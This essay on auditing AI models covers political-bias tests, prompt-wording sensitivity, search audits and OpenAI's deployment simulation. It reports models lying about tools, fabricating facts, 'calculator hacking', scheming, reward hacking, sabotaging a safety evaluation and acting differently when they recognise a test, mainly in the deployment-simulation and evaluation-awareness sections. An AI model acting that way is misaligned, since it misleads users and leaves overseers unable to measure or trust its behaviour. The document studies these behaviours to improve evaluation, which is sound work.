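Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, much as hiring audits swap the name on a CV. The test uses 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

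| Model | Even-handedness score | System prompt used |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic included system prompts in its tests where they were publicly available. The company acknowledges that these prompts can appreciably change the results, and Claude's includes an instruction to treat political views even-handedly. The scores for Claude therefore describe the assistant on Anthropic's own website. A company that builds a product on the same model can write different instructions, and an auditor of that product would need to test it with those instructions.

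Anthropic's test and OpenAI's can also give different results for the same behaviour. A model that amplifies the anger of liberal and conservative users equally could score high for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's rubric would penalize both replies. A model that avoids all the faults listed in OpenAI's rubric when answering questions might still write better persuasive essays for one side, which a test made up of questions could miss.

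The choice of grader affected the scores too. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, and its results differed most from Claude's on Llama 4's replies. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only called the issue complex instead of doing what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

Anthropic gave every pair equal weight but says that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. If a model is uneven only on immigration, and immigration accounts for 2% of the pairs but 20% of users' political requests, equal weighting makes the problem look ten times rarer than it is in those requests. The test also covers mainly US politics. It uses single replies to short prompts, so it can't show whether a model drifts towards a user's views over a long conversation.

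### Questionnaires and writing requests

Many earlier studies gave language models questionnaires designed for people. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two coordinates, one from left to right on economic questions and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social ones. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of the 12 studies that had given this test to language models used prompts meant to force a choice.

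Without an instruction to choose an answer, all ten models tested often failed to choose, and three of the four GPT models never chose. The models typically replied that an AI has no personal opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides. These models are now several generations old, but the result raises a problem for any questionnaire. If a model would normally decline to take a side, the side it takes when told to choose may reveal little about how it treats users.

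Röttger and colleagues then required the model to choose an answer and changed only the wording of the opening question. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its coordinates moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), on scales from −10 to 10. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election.

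Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it had to pick an option but mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. No proposition changed in the other direction. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to answer yes, which could explain part of the difference. Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should make claims about a model's behaviour in a particular setting, not about its political values in general.

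*IssueBench* later tested models in one such setting, writing assistance. Röttger and colleagues turned real requests into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and combined each with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative framings. They tested eight models from 2024 on 636,000 of the resulting 2,490,576 prompts. They classified the stance of each reply and counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its replies to the neutral framing took the same stance.

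Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and 111 of those stances were positive or negative rather than neutral. All the models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on all but three of the 20 issues for which the researchers had US voter opinion data. A model can therefore have stable tendencies across a thousand kinds of request even if its answers to single questions change with the wording.

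*IssueBench* combines realistic templates with realistic issues, but some of the resulting prompts are unrealistic. For example, one template asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap", and the design pairs it with every issue, including domestic violence. The researchers also removed duplicate templates, so a request that hundreds of people made counts no more than one made by a single person.

They also removed the slant from users' requests. One user had asked for a positive poem about Donald Trump's indictment, but the template asks only for a poem. Removing the slant shows a model's default stance, but real users who ask for a slanted text usually get one. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when the prompt framed the issue positively, and consistently negative ones on 197 when it framed the issue negatively. The default stances therefore do not show how often users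 receive one-sided texts, or in which direction.

### How much wording and format change scores

Wording and format also affect tests with correct answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes older experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst formats was as large as 56 points on one task, but the median gap across 53 tasks was 6.4 points. The median is a better guide than the extremes to what an auditor should have expected at the time.

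Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each group of alterations, they recorded the drop in accuracy under the most harmful one and averaged it over the benchmarks. The drops in percentage points were:

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
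|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The ranking of the models by robustness changes across the four rows. An auditor who tested only paraphrases would conclude that the small Llama model was more robust than GPT-5, but one who tested added quotation marks or line breaks would conclude that it was less robust. These results are worst cases within each group, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more fragile. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language.

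A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. A ranking counted as changed even if only two adjacent models swapped places, so many of these changes may have been small. Still, a lead of one or two points that a developer advertises may be due to the format of the questions.

Some tests are much less sensitive to wording and format. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models answered 97% to 99% of questions from a US law-school admission test correctly, whether they got no special prompt, an expert persona or a constrained answer format. Wording can have little effect when models are nearly always right. The study also tried only three prompt conditions and did not add typos.

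A model's overall political tendency can be stable across different wordings, even though political questions have no correct answer for its responses to converge on. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote for or against real parliamentary motions. Paraphrasing the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes, while larger models, such as GPT-4o-mini, were highly stable. The overall ideological pattern stayed the same under every paraphrase. Auditors therefore need to try more wordings to report a model's vote on one motion than to report an average over hundreds of motions.

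### Treating wording as a sample

Before attributing a changed answer to wording, an auditor has to measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 40 statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. Answers differed in 7.0% of comparisons between two wordings and in 4.2% of comparisons between identical prompts, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording could have been chance. With only eight models, the study could not establish that rewording has an extra effect on models in general.

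If the auditor has no interest in one wording over another, they can treat wording as a random factor. This means regarding the wordings in the test as a sample from all the ones they could have used, just as the questions are a sample of possible questions. If the auditor asks n questions in each of k wordings, the uncertainty of the average score is roughly:

standard error² = (spread between questions)² / n + (spread between wordings)² / k

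A model's average score can change with the wording of the questions, and the usual formula for the standard error does not include this variation. Suppose a model gives biased replies to 20% of questions, so that the standard deviation between questions is 40 percentage points, and its average score has a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings. With 1,000 questions in one wording, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but including the variation between wordings raises it to 3.3. Asking 100,000 questions in that wording would only reduce it to 3.0, while asking the original 1,000 questions in each of ten wordings would reduce it to 1.6. These figures leave out random variation between repeated answers and the effects of wordings on only some questions, which would add to the uncertainty.

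An average can also hide how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose two models both answer 80% of prompts correctly. One always gets the same 80% of questions right, and the other gets every question right in 80% of wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the variance in correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

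All the variance is between questions for the first model and within questions for the second. In the experiments, variance within questions made up more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Each prompt was run only once, so these shares include random variation as well as the effect of the alterations.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, applied this approach to the Political Compass Test. A full factorial design would have taken too many runs, so they used a Latin hypercube to draw 300 combinations of language, instructions, introductory text, answer labels, option order and other features, and gave the test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each coordinate C and prompt configuration s, they calculated:

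variance of C = average over s of Var(C | s) + variance over s of E(C | s)

The first term comes from the model's uncertainty about which option to choose when the prompt is fixed, and the second comes from changing the prompt. Auditors often try to avoid random variation by making a model always give its most probable answer, but Debevc and colleagues found that this mostly moves the uncertainty from the first term to the second. If a model is 51% likely to agree with a proposition, a slight rewording can reverse its most probable answer.

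Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, as in earlier studies. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the order of the options could matter much more. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", without regard to what the propositions said, would get a social score of +4.36 and look clearly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the options, the labels, or both, and averaged the results. This puts such a model at the centre of the chart, so a central position doesn't prove that a model is moderate. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, ended up there because its answers favoured neither side more often than chance would.

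An auditor who averages over prompts still has to choose Q. The 300 combinations gave 14 languages equal weight, although few services have users divided evenly among them. Since a user normally writes in one language, an auditor should report each language separately and average only over features that matter to nobody, such as whether the options have letters or numbers. Results should also be reported separately according to what users reveal about themselves. *Framing the Narrative* cites a study in Brazil in which many models moved towards the ideology the user declared. If an auditor averaged over left-wing and right-wing users, the two shifts could cancel out and make the model look neutral.

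The standard deviation of scores across wordings is easier to compare between audits than the gap between the best and worst scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten wordings and 5.0 with a hundred, so an auditor who tries more wordings will usually report a larger gap for the same model.

### Search queries from researchers and from voters

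Sampling many wordings does not help if they all come from people who write differently from the system's users. Search engine audits had this problem before chat assistants became common. In 2020, Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine pointed out in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections* that most earlier audits had used candidates' names or queries that the researchers had chosen.

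Before the 2018 US congressional elections, researchers asked voters what they had searched for or would search for, and got 2,526 queries from 392 people. They compared these with 495 partisan phrases that a large audit of Google had taken from politicians' speeches. Only seven matched a voter's query exactly. Exact matching is a strict test, since the politicians' phrases had one or two words and a typical voter's query had three, but the researchers concluded that politicians' speech is a poor guide to how voters search.

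The voters also asked about different topics. Only 391 of their queries named a candidate, and half of those added something else, such as the candidate's position on healthcare. Other queries were about where to vote or how to register. An audit that searches only for candidates' names cannot detect a search engine sending people to the wrong polling station, which could do more harm than a slanted article about a candidate. About 31% of the queries expressed a preference or slant under the researchers' broad definition, which included questions such as whether a candidate would win.

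*Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) used 161 queries about the US midterm elections, including some from this collection of voters' searches because its original list lacked partisan queries and general ones about candidates. The voters in the 2018 survey came from an online job platform and did not represent the electorate. Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues (2026), in *Google, how should I vote?*, instead used a representative survey of Swiss citizens to study how people word searches about a vote on retirement policy.

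However, different queries can return similar results. In *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) asked more than 1,000 liberals and conservatives in three states how they would search for information about a given Senate candidate. They ran the queries on Google the day before the election and measured overlap as the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set. The average overlap between the two sides was 17% for queries and 45% for the pages returned. Their queries also returned nearly the same mix of websites, with a correlation of 0.985. The correlation was still 0.970 when the researchers excluded queries that both sides had used.

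Whether liberals or conservatives supply the queries may therefore matter little in an audit of which websites voters see when they look up a candidate. But the study compared only queries about the same candidate, so it does not show that the choice of topics matters little. The finding also may not apply to language models, because a search engine selects from existing pages, while a language model writes a new reply to each prompt and can adopt the user's tone, as OpenAI's charged prompts showed. An auditor can check whether the source of the prompts matters by running prompts written by researchers and prompts written by users on the same model, then comparing the results topic by topic.

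## Test inputs taken from real conversations

An auditor who can replay real conversations doesn't have to guess how users write. A developer can have a new model replace the last answer in a stored conversation, then check the replacement for faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this deployment simulation. OpenAI had already graded real ChatGPT replies for political bias, but deployment simulation estimates how a model will behave before any user has tried it. The test distribution, Q, is recent use of the previous model. The forecast relies on Q being close to P, the use of the new model after its release.

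### From a stored conversation to a forecast

The method, as described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to and including the drawn message, and delete everything after it.
2. The new model answers that message in an environment meant to resemble the real product.
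3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each answer, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real answers, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

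Because the researchers sample messages rather than people, someone who sends 500 messages counts as much as 500 people who send one each. This weighting is correct for forecasting what share of replies will contain a fault, but forecasting what share of users will encounter one requires sampling users.

The new model writes only one answer per conversation, and any earlier answers come from the old model. The simulation therefore can't show how users would have reacted to the new answer, or how the conversation would have gone if the new model had answered from the start. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

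Step 5 exposes wrong forecasts but not a poor grader. If the grader misses half of a model's lies about its tools, it will probably do so before and after the release. The forecast would then look accurate even though the true rate was twice as high.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

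### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine kinds of forbidden content, so Williams and colleagues could compare it with deployment simulation on 27 cases, nine for each of three releases. In 13 cases, the rate of forbidden content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

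One likely reason is that prompts chosen because an old model failed on them show whether the new model still has those faults, but are less likely to reveal new ones. However, three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. No model gave an extremist reply to any of the Challenging Prompts, so the test showed no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, 9 of 10 predictions from deployment simulation were correct, compared with 7 of 10 from Challenging Prompts.

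Before a release, a developer has only the forecast and can't know which rates will actually change by at least 1.5 times. Based on the rounded rates in the paper, deployment simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those. Across all 27 cases, including many small changes, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

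Deployment simulation also forecasts the rate of each behaviour. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by much more. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
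|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 was nearly exact. The worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do a sum while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was triple GPT-5.2's, which made it 21 times the forecast.

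A much simpler forecast is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat it, using this score for each behaviour, where lower is better:

score = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Here r is the rate in real use and p is the forecast. Deployment simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the hypothesis. The score penalises an error of a given size, such as a factor of two, about ten times as heavily for a behaviour that is ten times as common. A few behaviours therefore decided the result. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

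Deployment simulation was closer to the real rate than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, with error measured as the ratio between forecast and real rate. This is partly because a forecast of no change is automatically within a factor of 1.5 of the truth when the rate changes by less than that, which makes it hard to beat. The simulation is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, and GPT-5.4 often didn't.

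Challenging Prompts can also produce rough rate forecasts. For each kind of content, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating test results to real rates, using only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Deployment simulation scored better in 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, deployment simulation had scored better in 8 categories.

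The team made only some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Registering forecasts before seeing the rates helps prevent fitting them to the outcomes, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

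There is less evidence on how well step 3 finds new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only new kind they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations. Assuming that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, they calculated with 95% confidence that no new kind occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies.

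### Errors from the conversations and from the environment

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, after its release. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

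forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate)

The first factor measures the effect of the conversations, because the model and the environment are the same in both of its parts. The second measures the effect of the environment, because the conversations in both of its parts come from the same period. The errors can partly cancel. For example, if the old conversations halve the rate and the environment raises it by half, the forecast is only a quarter too low.

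The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have accounted for at least a factor of about 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated answers with a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. A harder problem is that a model's answer can depend on things outside the conversation, such as search results or files that have changed since. Calculator hacking is the misuse of a tool, so its rate could change if the tool works differently in the simulation.

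The smaller effect of the conversations is encouraging for the method, but the evidence comes from successive versions of one product within a few months. The rate of a typical behaviour also varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing conversations from the most recent weeks, instead of from a long period as they did.

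Agents make the environment even harder to reproduce, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files or contact other services. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

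A language model judge compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator was basic. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. Matching these rates is a better test than fooling the judge, because a convincing tool response can still lead a model to behave differently than it would have with the real response. But the original session helps the simulator most when the new model takes a similar path, and a more capable model may not.

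### WildChat as a substitute for private conversations

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations, but some collections are public. The largest test so far used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer in each. The rates of misbehavior in the new answers differed from those in real use by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

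*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Predictions based on WildChat distinguished common faults from rare ones fairly well. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a fault that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to tell whether a fault's rate has doubled. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking occurred at a similar rate in the WildChat tests and in real use, although the WildChat conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year.

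WildChat did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or about work in the background. They report raw errors about 37 times those for other behaviours. This figure probably reflects a few extreme misses or a different way of averaging, because the mean error for all eight kinds of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour, including these six, was only 3.6 times. Poor results are unsurprising, though, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

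The researchers also drew the two samples differently. They took only the last answer from each WildChat conversation but drew ChatGPT messages from any point in a conversation, which gave longer conversations more weight. Some of WildChat's extra error may come from this difference rather than from its age or its users.

An outside auditor should expect larger errors than OpenAI's researchers had. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses, while an outsider who uses a developer's programming interface may get different instructions, tools and filters. Outsiders also rarely see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When the grader didn't have the chain of thought either, the mean error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty,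 which a grader can identify only with evidence that the model was uncertain.

WildChat may also work better for testing OpenAI's models than other companies' models, because it consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models. Only a developer can check this, by comparing the rates forecast from WildChat with the rates in its own traffic. Williams and colleagues call on other companies to do so.

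### Why a test on ordinary chats agreed with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of faults. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester, which invents long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining human oversight. The two methods ranked these eleven models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

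This is surprising because the inputs have so little in common. Petri's are synthetic, hostile and long, while most of WildChat's are short and harmless. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. One is that models that behave well in ordinary chats also tend to behave well when the stakes are high, so WildChat picks up a general tendency towards safety. The other is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, too much compliance or badly judged refusals. In that case, both tests measure general quality, and their agreement is only weak evidence that WildChat can predict rare and serious misbehaviour.

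These explanations could be tested by having Petri's score count only serious misbehaviour, such as attempts to escape oversight. The ranking should still match WildChat's if the first explanation is right, but might not if the second is. Until someone tries this, an auditor can't substitute a good result on ordinary chats for tests of sabotage.

The two tests may also agree partly because newer models generally did better on both. Any two measures that improve from one generation of models to the next will put old and new models in a similar order. Comparing models released in the same month would be a stricter test of the agreement. Some details of the comparison are also uncertain, because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models on the Petri chart from their release dates. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3,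 produced almost the same ranking but could have the same bias.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

Real conversations also have the advantage that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Monitors searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, OpenAI's term for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model.

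| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer's intentions, and reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. The classifier labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests in each of the six groups of traditional tests, including two private ones from OpenAI. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the 5% of real conversations that it labelled as tests came from users who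 were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, so some of them were in a sense tests.

Some similarity between the figures for real and simulated conversations is expected, because the user's messages are real in both. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier answers come from an older model, and a new model might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

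Before OpenAI's study, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had found that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, they had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test and one real transcript at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people spotted tests more easily in transcripts from agents. These rates are lower than OpenAI's, but the models were older and the datasets more varied, so the difference doesn't show how much models have improved.

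The classifier measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show whether the model considers this during the test. It identified almost every transcript from the 15 scheming tests, but in 8 of those tests GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. Nearly all of the 26.8% of transcripts that did mention one came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied more than half of all transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. A developer who left out that test would have reported a rate under 2%.

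Recognising tests biases an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. If it never fails when it classifies a conversation as a test, and fails 2% of the time otherwise, it will fail in 0.02% of tests and 1.9% of real conversations. If recognition doesn't affect its behaviour, it will fail 2% of the time in both, and the audit will be accurate.

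Williams and colleagues had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average rating was about 50 in scheming tests, 73 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These ratings depend on the model's written reasoning, which may not be what caused its decisions. Experiments can get closer to the cause by changing the model's awareness while keeping the situation the same. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* and found that OpenAI's reasoning models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites newer joint work with OpenAI in which awareness of tests and oversight also affected behaviour.

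When a model can recognise a test, the measured failure rate can therefore be too low, by an amount that varies between models and tests. Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem for ordinary behaviour. It does not help auditors learn whether a model would sabotage a safety test, because a model seldom has the opportunity to do so in ordinary conversations.

### What past conversations leave out

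Old conversations contain only the requests people made to the old model. A new model that can book travel or control a laboratory will get requests that nobody had reason to make before. Suppose such requests make up 2% of use after the release and the model mishandles 1% of them. That adds 20 failures per 100,000 replies, more than GPT-5.4's rate for violent wrongdoing, and the forecast includes none of them. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results for GPT-5 models are not evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change this much. World events, the time of year and new privacy rules can also change the mix of requests.

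Deliberate misuse is underrepresented for a different reason. Attackers write each message in response to the last answer and try another approach when one fails, so stored conversations contain attacks suited to the old model. Attackers may have stopped using a trick because the old model always refused it, even if the trick would work on the new one. The new model also gives only one answer in the simulation, so nobody follows up on a partial success.

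Rare failures are hard to measure even when users mean no harm. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the result with importance weights. This would help only with rare failures in situations that appear in the stored conversations.

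The sample also includes only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business customers with ChatGPT Enterprise, its own employees, its coding tool Codex, and products that other companies build on its models. For technical reasons, it also dropped every conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore don't cover a patient who uploads a blood test or a bank that uses the model to answer its customers. The check after release used the same exclusions, so it could not reveal errors in those uses. People may choose temporary chats because the subject is sensitive, in which case the sample would contain too few of the conversations where a bad answer does the most harm.

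### Who can use real conversations

Developers can replay conversations from their own products, but outsiders depend on what companies or users share. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, described three ways researchers could get such data: users could donate their conversations, or companies could publish reports on how people use their products or share data with researchers directly. WildChat is similar to a donation, because its users agreed to publication in return for free access. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they may avoid some subjects if they know strangers will read their messages.

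Anthropic tried a form of direct sharing in 2026, which it believes produced the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*). Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without reading any of them. The researchers wrote questions, such as whether the assistant disagreed with the user at any point. Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic passed on only counts and descriptions of groups of similar conversations (Anthropic, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026).

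The outside teams could not replay the conversations with another model, so the pilot did not allow deployment simulation. But auditors can still learn something about P from it. If 4% of the counted conversations are about health, an auditor can write or collect health prompts, test the model on them, and weight the result at 4%. METR's sample, from the coding tool Claude Code, spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare use before and after. Such comparisons could show how much a new model changes the mix of requests, which is one source of error in forecasts based on old conversations.

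The privacy safeguards remove some of what a safety auditor would look for. Anthropic dropped groups with too few conversations or users, so a fault that affected only a handful of people would not appear as a separate group. It plans to raise these minimums substantially, even though outside privacy experts failed to identify any user in the published data. Staff also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, including descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The pilot excluded business customers and anyone using Claude through Anthropic's API.

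How the researchers word a question can also bias the results. If they ask Claude to name a problem in each conversation and don't allow "none" as an answer, it will name one even where the assistant behaved well. Anthropic advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions.

The arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 give outsiders deeper access, but mainly for other purposes. Anthropic wants METR's team to understand its systems nearly as well as the company does. Dmytro Syzov reported in October 2026 for the Ukrainian site Internetua that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data. That rule limits what METR can publish but doesn't determine which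 conversations it may study.

Even with such access, readers may see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though that assessment is about research inside the company, not users. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

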